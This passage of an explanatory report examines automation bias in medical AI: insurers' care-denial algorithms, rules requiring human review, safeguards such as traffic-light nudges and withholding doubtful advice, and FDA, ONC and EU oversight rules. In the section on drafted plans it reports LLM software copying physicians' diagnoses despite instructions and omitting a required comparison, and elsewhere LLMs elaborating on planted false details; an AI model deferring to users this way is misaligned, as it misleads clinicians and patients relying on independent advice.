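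Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit. Potter describes another suit, against Cigna, over a system that allegedly let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one per second. If that is true, a doctor's signature on a denial is poor evidence that the doctor considered the patient.

### Rules that require a person to decide

Medicare tightened its rules for private plans in 2023. Plans must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, clinical notes and the doctor's recommendations. Under guidance issued in February 2024, a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but it may not end the care based on that prediction alone and must reassess the patient first. Before a plan denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another suitable health professional must review the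 decision.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, places similar limits on health insurers under state regulation. An insurer's AI system may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and it may not itself deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional can make that decision, after considering the patient's history and the treating clinician's recommendation. The law probably would not have helped Lokken, even if he had lived in California, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans.

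Both sets of rules reflect the fact that an average over similar patients cannot determine what one patient needs. The rules are hard to enforce because a reviewer can open the patient's notes and still accept the algorithm's recommendation. Regulators would need to know how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they disagree with the tool, and whether disagreement affects their pay.

Medicare is also testing AI in its traditional programme, where doctors seldom need approval before treatment. WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a six-year trial that began in January 2026, covers selected services in six states. These include nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. Technology companies use AI to help check whether a request meets Medicare's coverage rules. The software can support an approval, but only a licensed clinician can decide to refuse payment.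 Doctors can treat patients without requesting approval first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

The case for WISeR is that some of these procedures are costly and do little for many of the patients who receive them. But Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent. Performance measures also affect their payment, and Medicare audits their decisions, but the companies still have a financial reason to prefer refusals. Requiring human review doesn't remove this conflict of interest, because the companies employ the reviewers.

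### Targets for following the rule

Insurers and employers can also reward clinicians for following recommendations. Medicare pays private plans more for high star ratings, which measure quality, and Healthcare Dive's *Tracking Medicare Advantage star ratings lawsuits* (2026) reports that billions of dollars depend on these ratings. Medicare rates plans rather than individual doctors, but many plans pay medical practices bonuses for meeting the same targets.

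One common target is a blood pressure below 140/90. If the 74-year-old woman's pressure stayed higher, she would usually count against her doctor, even if she preferred that to feeling dizzy. The measure excludes some frail patients, but those her age must also have an advanced illness, so dizziness and a considered preference would not be enough to exclude her.

Targets can still improve care, especially when the right action hardly varies between patients. Pronovost and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, followed Michigan intensive care units that adopted five steps for inserting tubes into large veins, such as washing hands and cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step. Infections fell by up to 66% over 18 months. The study had no comparison group, but skipping a step such as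 hand washing would have helped few patients. In more complicated decisions, variation can also be a sign of poor care. For example, physicians treating American veterans prescribed warfarin almost regardless of stroke risk before they began using a risk score.

A target does more harm when the doctor must first work out what is wrong. American hospitals once had a target of giving pneumonia patients antibiotics within four hours. *Misdiagnosis of Community-Acquired Pneumonia and Inappropriate Utilization of Antibiotics* (Kanwar et al., 2007) compared patients admitted with that diagnosis before and after one hospital adopted the target. The share who still had the diagnosis at discharge fell from 76% to 59%. Doctors seem to have met the target by starting treatment before they were sure of the diagnosis, giving antibiotics to more people who didn't need them.

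English general practices have had more freedom to make exceptions. Under a payment scheme introduced in 2004, a doctor could exclude a patient from a target if the treatment was unsuitable or the patient refused it. In *Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians*, Doran and colleagues (2008) found that practices excluded a median of 5.3% of patients, and they found little sign of widespread abuse. Doctors could therefore follow their judgement without losing money, though unusually high exclusion rates could still prompt an inspection.

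An employer that sets a target for agreement with an algorithm can also force clinicians to make mistakes. If a tool is right for 950 patients in 1,000, a perfect clinician would follow it 95% of the time, and a 98% target would require her to follow at least 30 wrong recommendations. Another clinician could reach 95% by rejecting 50 correct recommendations and accepting every wrong one. The employer can't tell these two clinicians apart without reviewing the cases in which they disagreed with the tool.

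naviHealth's alleged target was stricter. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that internal documents set a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. The goal probably applied to an average across many patients, so a coordinator could have let one person stay longer if others left early. But if the algorithm underestimated what her patients needed as a group, she could not have met the goal without cutting some of their care short.

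## Which designs and working habits keep judgement active?

A clinician who faces no penalty for overriding a tool still has to notice when it is wrong. Explanations, which designers hoped would help, made little difference in Jabbour's experiment with biased predictions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice. Of the 13 studies that measured whether explanations changed performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

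Explanations may reduce overreliance on an algorithm only when they make its answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations helped only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A doctor can check a drug dose against a cited table in seconds, but checking a diagnosis may mean working through the whole case again.

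### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that push people to think before they accept an answer, such as a checklist, a pause or a requirement to rule out an alternative. Doctors used them against diagnostic error before researchers applied them to AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 American adults recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, using suggestions from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click, wait 30 seconds or give their own answer before seeing them.

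When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its explanation identified the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people given a forcing step and 49% for people with no AI. Forcing therefore prevented a little under half of the drop in accuracy. The three forcing steps worked about equally well.

Across all questions, people scored 57% with forcing and 56% without it. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that forcing lowered scores by about five points when the AI was right (67% compared with 72%). Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes one commentator who expects professionals in fields such as healthcare to tolerate more friction than ordinary users.

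Results from medicine are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* reports a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric violence risk in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) cites a 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues that found forcing strategies ineffective against bias in diagnoses made without AI. Buçinca's team found that people who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from forcing, but Küper and colleagues found that this trait had no significant effect on how much dermatologists relied on AI.

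### Whose opinion comes first?

The forcing step best suited to medicine is having doctors record their own view before they see the AI's. A doctor who does this has practised reaching a diagnosis and can compare hers with the advice. The records also let the hospital calculate how often clinicians adopt correct advice and resist wrong advice.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the order in which physicians and AI give their opinions. Seventy American physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. One group saw the AI's opinion before answering, and the other answered first, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise. In both groups, the software, built on GPT-4, could also list where its opinion and the physician's agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis.

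| Method | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with usual references only | 146 | 75% |
| Physicians with AI as second opinion | 146 | 82% |
| Physicians with AI as first opinion | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

The 75% is the second-opinion group's score before they saw the AI's answers. The AI's median score was 89.5%, which the paper's summary gives as 90%. Neither group of physicians did significantly better or worse than the AI alone.

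The three-point difference between answering first and seeing the AI's opinion first could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. They were also slightly faster, averaging 631 seconds per case versus 688. The gap grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. For a doctor with 20 such cases a day, answering first would add 19 to 31 minutes.

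Everett's team planted no errors, so their trial provides little evidence about which order protects better against wrong advice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this by making an AI system fail gradually. They asked 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally none.

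Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Recording their own answer first did not help. In the last block, those who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first, though with 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that gap could be due to chance. The unaided answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so participants who answered first were giving up correct answers they had just recorded. Across both groups, participants' confidence in themselves fell faster than their trust in the AI, and only six of the 48 reported without prompting that the system had got worse.

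Jackson's review found one more study that compared the two orders, and doctors in it also did better when they saw the AI's opinion first. So there is little reason to expect doctors to be more accurate if they answer first. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that answering first may still preserve diagnostic skill, which is a better argument for it, but nobody seems to have tested this over months of use.

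### Comments on a drafted plan

Some tools critique the doctor's management plan instead of proposing one. The idea dates from at least 1983, when Perry Miller described such a program, ATTENDING. The doctor has to do the reasoning first, and then reads only about the points the software flags as problems.

Penda Health's AI Consult works this way and has had the most realistic test of any safeguard here. In the Kenyan trial, it improved treatment plans without lengthening visits, but officers often dismissed good advice, and patients' outcomes did not clearly change. The trial compared the tool with no tool, so it can't show whether commenting on a draft is better than giving advice at the start.

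A tool that has been given the draft can be influenced by it, as Lopez and colleagues also found. Everett's team instructed their software to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. But in a sample of 58 cases, the software's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received the physician's answers, compared with 3% when it had not. In 10% of second-opinion cases, the software left out the comparison of the two opinions it was supposed to display.

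Written instructions are therefore an unreliable way to keep the model's opinion separate from the doctor's. A hospital could instead send the model the case without the doctor's draft, store its answer, and compare the two in a second request. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* similarly suggests starting with a neutral prompt and recording both opinions before either side sees the other's, though it presents this as an idea to test.

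### A traffic light for each answer

A simple warning has produced the best result against planted errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could choose to consult. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, also received a nudge, a prompt that steers a decision without restricting it.

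The nudge had two parts. A line at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. Below it, a number and a coloured light showed how confident three LLMs from different developers were in that recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light would be red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange otherwise.

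Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This average covers all six cases, so some of the gain could have come from trusting good advice more. If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed advice, physicians scored about 15 points higher on those. The interval also includes benefits too small to matter much. The nudge takes only seconds to read, and its main drawback is probably that a red or orange light leads physicians to reject some good advice.

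The trial tested both parts together, and the coloured light may account for most of the effect. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, extra information about an AI tool did not significantly change physicians' confidence in their decisions or their views of its effectiveness. A stated accuracy can also backfire. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the figure of 96% led their participants to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the AI.

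### When the rating models share the error

A light based on other models' ratings works only if those models can detect the mistake. Suppose ChatGPT gives wrong advice in 100 cases, and each of three rating models wrongly approves 20 of them. If the rating models' errors are independent, all three will approve about one of the 100 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%). If all three were trained on the same outdated treatment and approve the same 20, doctors will see 20 wrong answers with a reassuring light. They might have questioned some of those answers without the light.

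*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models make more similar errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although they had no publicly known link. Choosing models from different developers therefore only partly protects against shared errors.

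*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study whose title, *Nine judges, two effective votes*, puts a number on the problem. A standard formula for correlated measurements says that n judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones, where r is the correlation between them. Nine judges are worth two if r is about 0.44. With the same correlation, three judges are worth only 1.6.

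The panel in the nudge trial probably had an easier task than it would have in a hospital. The registered plan was to use Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so the panel included the model that had written the recommendations. But the researchers inserted the errors afterwards, and GPT-5.1 may have flagged them easily because it would not have made them itself. It is less likely to flag its own mistakes. Repeating the trial with ChatGPT's own errors would be a fairer test. The designers could also add a check that does not depend on an LLM, such as a drug interaction database.

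### Withholding doubtful advice

A developer can also hide the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians to look for a torn knee ligament on 200 scans, with and without AI. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI. Across 8,000 readings, 833 wrong diagnoses became right with the AI and 132 right ones became wrong, accounting for 45.5% of the remaining errors. The clinicians had seen a confidence level and a colour with each AI diagnosis, so displaying uncertainty had not prevented these errors. In interviews afterwards, they denied that the AI had misled them.

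Wang and colleagues then identified a range of AI scores in which the advice was more likely to turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one than to correct a wrong one. They estimated that hiding the advice in that range would prevent 41.7% of the errors the advice introduced, or about 55 of the 132. No clinician has used the resulting system, and the estimate is probably optimistic because they used the same readings to choose the range and to estimate the benefit.

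Hiding an AI's doubtful advice can also remove useful advice. Suppose the AI is right in 70 of its 100 least certain cases, and clinicians working alone would be right in 60 of them. Hiding its answers could then lead to up to ten fewer correct diagnoses, even though 30 of the hidden answers were wrong. The developer has to compare the AI's accuracy with that of the people who will use it, and the best threshold for hiding advice may differ between a specialist and a trainee.

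Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated this approach with emergency department records from two American hospitals. A second model predicted when the first was likely to be wrong or uncertain and hid those predictions. When the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, this arrangement did better than the clinicians alone. The clinicians' original decisions were real, but their responses to the AI were simulated using rules the researchers wrote, such as always accepting a warning about an elderly patient.

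Real clinicians might misread a blank screen. In the English mammography experiment, readers caught fewer cancers when the software had marked nothing. If a blank screen can mean either "normal" or "too uncertain to say", some doctors will assume the patient is well, so the software should display a notice when it gives no assessment because of uncertainty.

Showing clinicians how uncertain the AI is had mixed results in the two studies Jackson and colleagues found. In one, clinicians' diagnoses improved overall but got worse when the AI expressed high certainty. In the other, explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not less experienced clinicians.

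### Training clinicians to question AI

AI-literacy training is supposed to teach clinicians how models fail and how to check their answers. No published trial appears to have tested its effect by randomly assigning doctors to training or no training and giving both groups the same flawed advice. Neither the nudge trial, in which everyone had at least ten hours' training, nor the earlier Lahore trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had an untrained group for comparison.

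Indirect evidence on whether training helps doctors use AI well is mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from LLMs if they are also trained. In Jackson's review, however, education did not change clinicians' trust in AI, and clinicians who knew more about AI did no better with it, or did worse. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes an experiment in which an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Whatever they thought of AI beforehand, most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them. This suggests that teaching doctors to be sceptical of AI in general may not help them notice a particular error.

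Training in specific skills may be more useful. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a test by Omar and colleagues, who put one false detail, such as an invented laboratory value, into each of 300 written cases. Six LLMs accepted and elaborated on the false detail in 66% of their answers on average. A prompt designed to prevent this cut the figure to 44%. A doctor can learn to write such a prompt in minutes, but a hospital could also build it into the software so that no one has to remember it.

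### Scheduled practice without AI

Pilots practise flying by hand in case the automation fails, and some doctors want similar practice in medicine. In letters about the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, van de Sande's team proposed regular periods of work or simulation with the software off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Another letter recommended such sessions for trainees, along with formal tests of competence and teaching on the growths that are hardest to see.

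Nobody has tested whether a schedule of this kind preserves skill, or how much practice would be enough. The Polish data give some reason for doubt. After the centres installed the software, doctors still did 47% of the colonoscopies in the study without it. If the software caused the fall in unaided detection, that much unaided practice did not prevent it. But the doctors had no special feedback on those examinations, and deliberate practice with feedback might work better.

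Practising without the software also puts some patients at risk. If it raises adenoma detection by about eight percentage points, as in randomised trials, every 100 colonoscopies done without it will leave about eight more patients with undetected adenomas. Simulators and recorded examinations avoid this risk but take staff time. An audit is cheaper and would at least show whether a department has lost skill before it pays for a remedy.

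### How the safeguards compare

Four factors recur in the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed: the clinician's expertise (34 studies), explanations (19), whether the advice was correct (13) and the clinician's existing attitude to AI (11). Wrong advice nearly always lowered performance, and clinicians who distrusted AI beforehand generally accepted less of its advice. Expertise had less consistent effects. Nine studies found that AI helped experts and others about equally, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more. A hospital can't quickly change its staff's expertise or attitudes. It can change things such as the order of opinions or the display of uncertainty, but only one or two studies have examined each of these.

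Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed clinicians over time. None examined the effect of telling clinicians how well they were using the tool, although Penda's coaching suggests this could be worthwhile. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that review articles also mostly recommend safeguards without assessing whether they work.

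This table ranks the safeguards by the strength of the evidence that they help.

| Safeguard | Best evidence | Tested on real patients? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Comments on a drafted plan | Better-rated decisions in a randomised trial at 16 clinics | Yes, with no clear effect on outcomes |
| 2. Stated accuracy and traffic light | Higher scores in one randomised trial with planted errors | No |
| 3. Own view first | Helped laypeople; no gain in accuracy for doctors over seeing AI first | Only as part of AI Consult |
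| 4. Withholding doubtful advice | Simulations | No |
| 5. AI-literacy training | No comparison of trained and untrained doctors | No |
| 6. Scheduled practice without AI | Proposals only | No |

Researchers have tested recording one's own view first in more experiments than the traffic light, but it ranks lower because the results with doctors were disappointing. Those experiments measured accuracy within a single session of an hour or so, which is too short to test the main remaining argument for the habit, that it keeps doctors in practice.

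## What do regulators, professional bodies and hospitals require?

Few regulators require a particular safeguard, such as a traffic light or a recorded first opinion. Most rely on a clinician who can check and reject the software's advice. In the United States, whether software needs government review depends partly on whether a clinician can check its advice. The European Union (EU) requires developers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it.

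### When is decision support a medical device?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision support that meets all four of these criteria, simplified here from the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or monitors.
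2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or published studies.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or recommends options to her.
4. It enables her to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

Software that marks growths during a colonoscopy analyses images, so it is a medical device no matter how well it explains its results. Software that recommends treatments directly to patients is also a medical device.

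The FDA recommends that developers meet the requirement for independent review by explaining in plain language who the software is for, what information it needs, how they built it and how well it performed in tests. The software should also alert the clinician if the patient's data are missing or look wrong. The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions can't meet the independent-review requirement, because people rely too much on automated suggestions, especially when they are in a hurry.

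The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions that were not in the law. The most important change is to the treatment of software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. Such software still falls outside the exemption, but the FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA's examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic and a score that predicts future heart disease. A score that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours remains subject to the rules.

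The FDA had defended some of its stricter positions only a year earlier, according to the National Law Review. The agency also made the changes without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for revisions of this size.

Software may lack the facts needed to tell whether only one option is appropriate. A third drug might have looked like the only reasonable choice from the record of the 74-year-old woman with high blood pressure. Once she said she had stopped a tablet because of dizziness, her doctor had several options.

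### A cited answer and an unexplained score

None of the FDA's examples mentions an LLM, so how the criteria apply to a tool such as OpenEvidence is partly a matter of interpretation. The closest example is software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. The FDA classes it as a device because the clinician can't open the full study reports and the software doesn't identify which studies best match the patient. In a similar example about cancer drugs, the software provides the full reports, summarises the strength of each study and explains its ranking, so it is exempt.

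An LLM's answer could probably qualify if it did the same for a non-urgent decision. Links to abstracts alone might not be enough. A tool that interpreted an uploaded heart tracing would be a device.

A tool can pass this test even if its users never open a reference. A real reference may also fail to support the answer, and physicians in the CORA experiment often gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Checking properly takes time. The resident in the 1992 seizure case needed half an hour, and even five minutes spent checking one answer per patient would add 100 minutes to the day of a doctor who sees 20 patients. The FDA's examples describe clinicians whom the developer expects to have "sufficient time and training", but the guidance can't ensure that they have the time.

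The FDA may yet write separate rules for LLMs. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on the "unique risks" of generative AI, as Reuter (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*.

An unexplained risk score is much less likely to qualify as non-device software. The FDA gives the example of software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The developer states its purpose and overall performance, but clinicians can't tell which facts from the record it used, which mattered most, or whether the patients in its training data resembled theirs. The FDA therefore classes it as a device. It also classes sepsis alerts as devices because they support urgent decisions, so explaining them better would not change their classification.

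These criteria depend partly on how easily a clinician can check the software, and little on its accuracy. An opaque score that had saved lives in a large trial would still count as a device, while a well-explained tool that gave mediocre advice might never need FDA review. This makes sense if clinicians catch most of the mediocre advice, but the developer doesn't have to test whether they do.

### The label that ends on 28 December

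The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets standards for certified health record software, has required some information about software that the FDA doesn't review. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. They include who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, and descriptions of its training data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

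ONC is abolishing both requirements in a rule known as HTI-5. The GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the effective date as 28 December 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. HTI-5 also removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, and the government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion.

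A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the source attributes to a nutrition label. Some commenters argued that the label's main readers were the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety, not the doctor at the bedside. This answers ONC's point about clinicians well. For example, a buyer who learns that a score predicts cost instead of illness can ask, before anyone uses it, whether it disadvantages some patients. But nobody seems to have shown that the label improved hospitals' choices in the two years it existed.

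The discrimination rules only partly replace it. They require hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision support tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. The score that used cost as a stand-in for illness did not use race at all, so a hospital might have missed it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their contracts. A large hospital system may be able to insist on this, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power.

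### Europe's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, hospitals and other users must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

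AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. Current European device law requires this assessment for most software intended to inform diagnosis or treatment. It has no exemption for software whose advice a clinician can check, so a tool that does not need FDA review in the United States may need an outside assessment in Europe.

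The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duty of human oversight for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. This set of amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to a European Parliament summary, the delay gives time to prepare standards and support. Stand-alone high-risk systems, which include software for triaging emergency patients, must comply from 2 December 2027.

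The duty may change again before then. The amendments let the European Commission limit the Act's requirements where device law already has similar ones, as CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports. The Commission has also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*.

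Article 14 is more demanding than the American criteria, because the overseer must be able to stop the system as well as understand it. However, being aware of automation bias gives little protection against it. The physicians in the Lahore trial who did badly when the AI's answers contained planted errors had all been trained to evaluate such answers. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

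### Who is responsible in the end?

Professional bodies give doctors final responsibility. The UK's General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, says they are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. Its core standards, *Good Medical Practice* (2024), also require doctors to recognise and work within the limits of their competence.

The World Medical Association's International Code of Medical Ethics, revised in 2022, requires physicians to take responsibility for their individual medical decisions and not to change a sound medical judgement because someone instructs them to for non-medical reasons. The association's statement on AI, revised in 2025, calls for keeping a physician in the loop. A doctor could cite the ethics code if a manager told her to agree with an algorithm 98% of the time, but the code would not stop her employer from withholding her bonus if she refused.

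American Medical Association (AMA) policy calls for a qualified human at set points in any decision that AI influences, and earlier when the potential harm to the patient is greater. It defines this person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. This standard is strict if AI use weakens unaided skill, because a physician who qualifies when the hospital buys the tool could no longer qualify several years later. The policy doesn't include a way for hospitals to check whether physicians still qualify.

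The AMA also argues that developers should accept liability for failures of autonomous systems, and that an organisation should bear liability if it makes physicians use AI in a way that prevents them from reducing the risk. These policy positions do not bind courts.

### What hospitals check

In 2025 Paige Nong and colleagues reported that 65% of American hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked them for bias. Local testing matters because a model can do much worse in a hospital than in its developer's tests, as Epic's first sepsis model did in Michigan.

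Duke Health in North Carolina requires staff to register algorithms with an oversight committee. Before clinicians see a new model's predictions, the team runs it on current patients and compares the predictions with the patients' outcomes. The committee reviews the model again before general use. Stanford Health Care also assesses whether staff have the capacity to act on a tool's predictions. In 2024 its team reported that it had assessed six tools this way and that two had moved on to planning and implementation.

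Hospitals also need a way to turn a tool off. The University of Michigan's hospital turned off Epic's sepsis model in April 2020, after the COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients and the model began producing spurious alerts.

A tool can also stop working without anyone noticing. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an alert that reminded doctors to test thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug. The alert stopped appearing when another computer system changed the drug's internal code, and it took years for anyone to find out. Counting overrides would not have revealed this, because doctors can't override an alert they never see. A hospital also needs to track how often each alert appears.

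Overrides can reveal alerts that appear when they shouldn't. Researchers at the Brigham's parent organisation read the comments that clinicians typed when they dismissed alerts, and found that irritable comments often pointed to a malfunctioning rule. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee asked clinicians to review alerts and remove or improve the poor ones, which cut the number of alerts by about 15%.

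These programmes check the software much more than the people who use it. No hospital appears to have published a routine audit of its clinicians' performance with and without AI, or regular tests of their unaided skill after introducing a tool. British breast screening has a scheme close to a skill check, called PERFORMS, in which readers assess sets of 60 difficult mammograms with known results. Each year, a department could have its readers assess one set with AI and a similar set without it. This would take some staff time but put no patient at risk.

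In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance on AI. It recommends formal governance, continuing quality checks, staff training and confidential reporting of safety problems.

### Does a human reviewer make a system safe?

A clinician's review can make a tool's advice less safe, contrary to the assumption behind all these rules. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 40 of them are wrong. A clinician who catches half of the wrong ones prevents 20 mistakes. If she also rejects 3% of the 960 correct ones, she introduces about 29 mistakes, so her review leaves patients worse off overall if every mistake does equal harm.

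Her review helps only if she rejects no more than about 2% of the correct recommendations. If the tool improved so that only 10 in 1,000 recommendations were wrong, that limit would fall to 0.5%. Her review helps more if the mistakes she catches are the dangerous ones, as they might be if she knows something that isn't in the record.

Experiments also suggest that adding a person doesn't reliably help. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did better where people alone were more accurate than the AI.

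A hospital can have a policy of human oversight without providing any of the conditions that make review useful. Reviewers need time, which they would not have had in the batch denials alleged in the Cigna lawsuit. They also need information, which American hospitals will have to obtain for themselves after 28 December. They must be competent enough to recognise a mistake, and free to disagree without losing pay or being sued for it.

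The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't perform the required oversight, and that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. In his view, they also let agencies and developers shift responsibility to the employee who makes the final decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an employee a "moral crumple zone", because the employee protects the system by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

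This could easily happen in medicine. A company might build a tool with a hidden flaw, a hospital might buy it without testing it, and a manager might allow ten minutes per patient. The doctor who accepts the flawed advice had the least influence over these decisions, but she signs the order. If professional codes make her responsible, the company and the hospital have little reason to fix the problem unless they also carry some of the liability, as the AMA proposes.

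Regulators still have good reasons to require that a person be involved. A clinician can notice that a patient is unsteady, ask whether he takes his tablets, and stop using a system that has clearly broken down. Patients can ask the clinician to explain a decision, and a regulator can take away her licence. Oversight under Article 14 is also meant to catch the risks that remain after developers have met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality.

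Human review can also change many decisions when the reviewers have real authority. In WISeR, Medicare's trial of AI for approving treatment, software in Texas approved 62% of requests and clinicians raised the total to 84%, according to records that Nonalgorithmic describes. The clinicians approved 58% of the requests that the software had not, so many patients would have had a different answer if the software's result had been final. The software can't refuse payment, so the approvals it withheld weren't all mistakes, and the figures don't show whether the clinicians were right.

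Green's criticism applies more strongly to the United States than to Europe. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight in addition to testing and risk management, though all of these requirements have been delayed. In the United States, decision support can avoid FDA review because a clinician can check it, so her check replaces the regulator's. If she doesn't have time, there may be no other check unless her hospital has set one up.

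Green argues that institutions should have to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. Airports already test their security screeners with software that occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener notices, and then reveals that it was a test. A hospital could similarly add old scans, with advice known to be wrong, to a radiologist's list and tell her that each was a test as soon as she answers.
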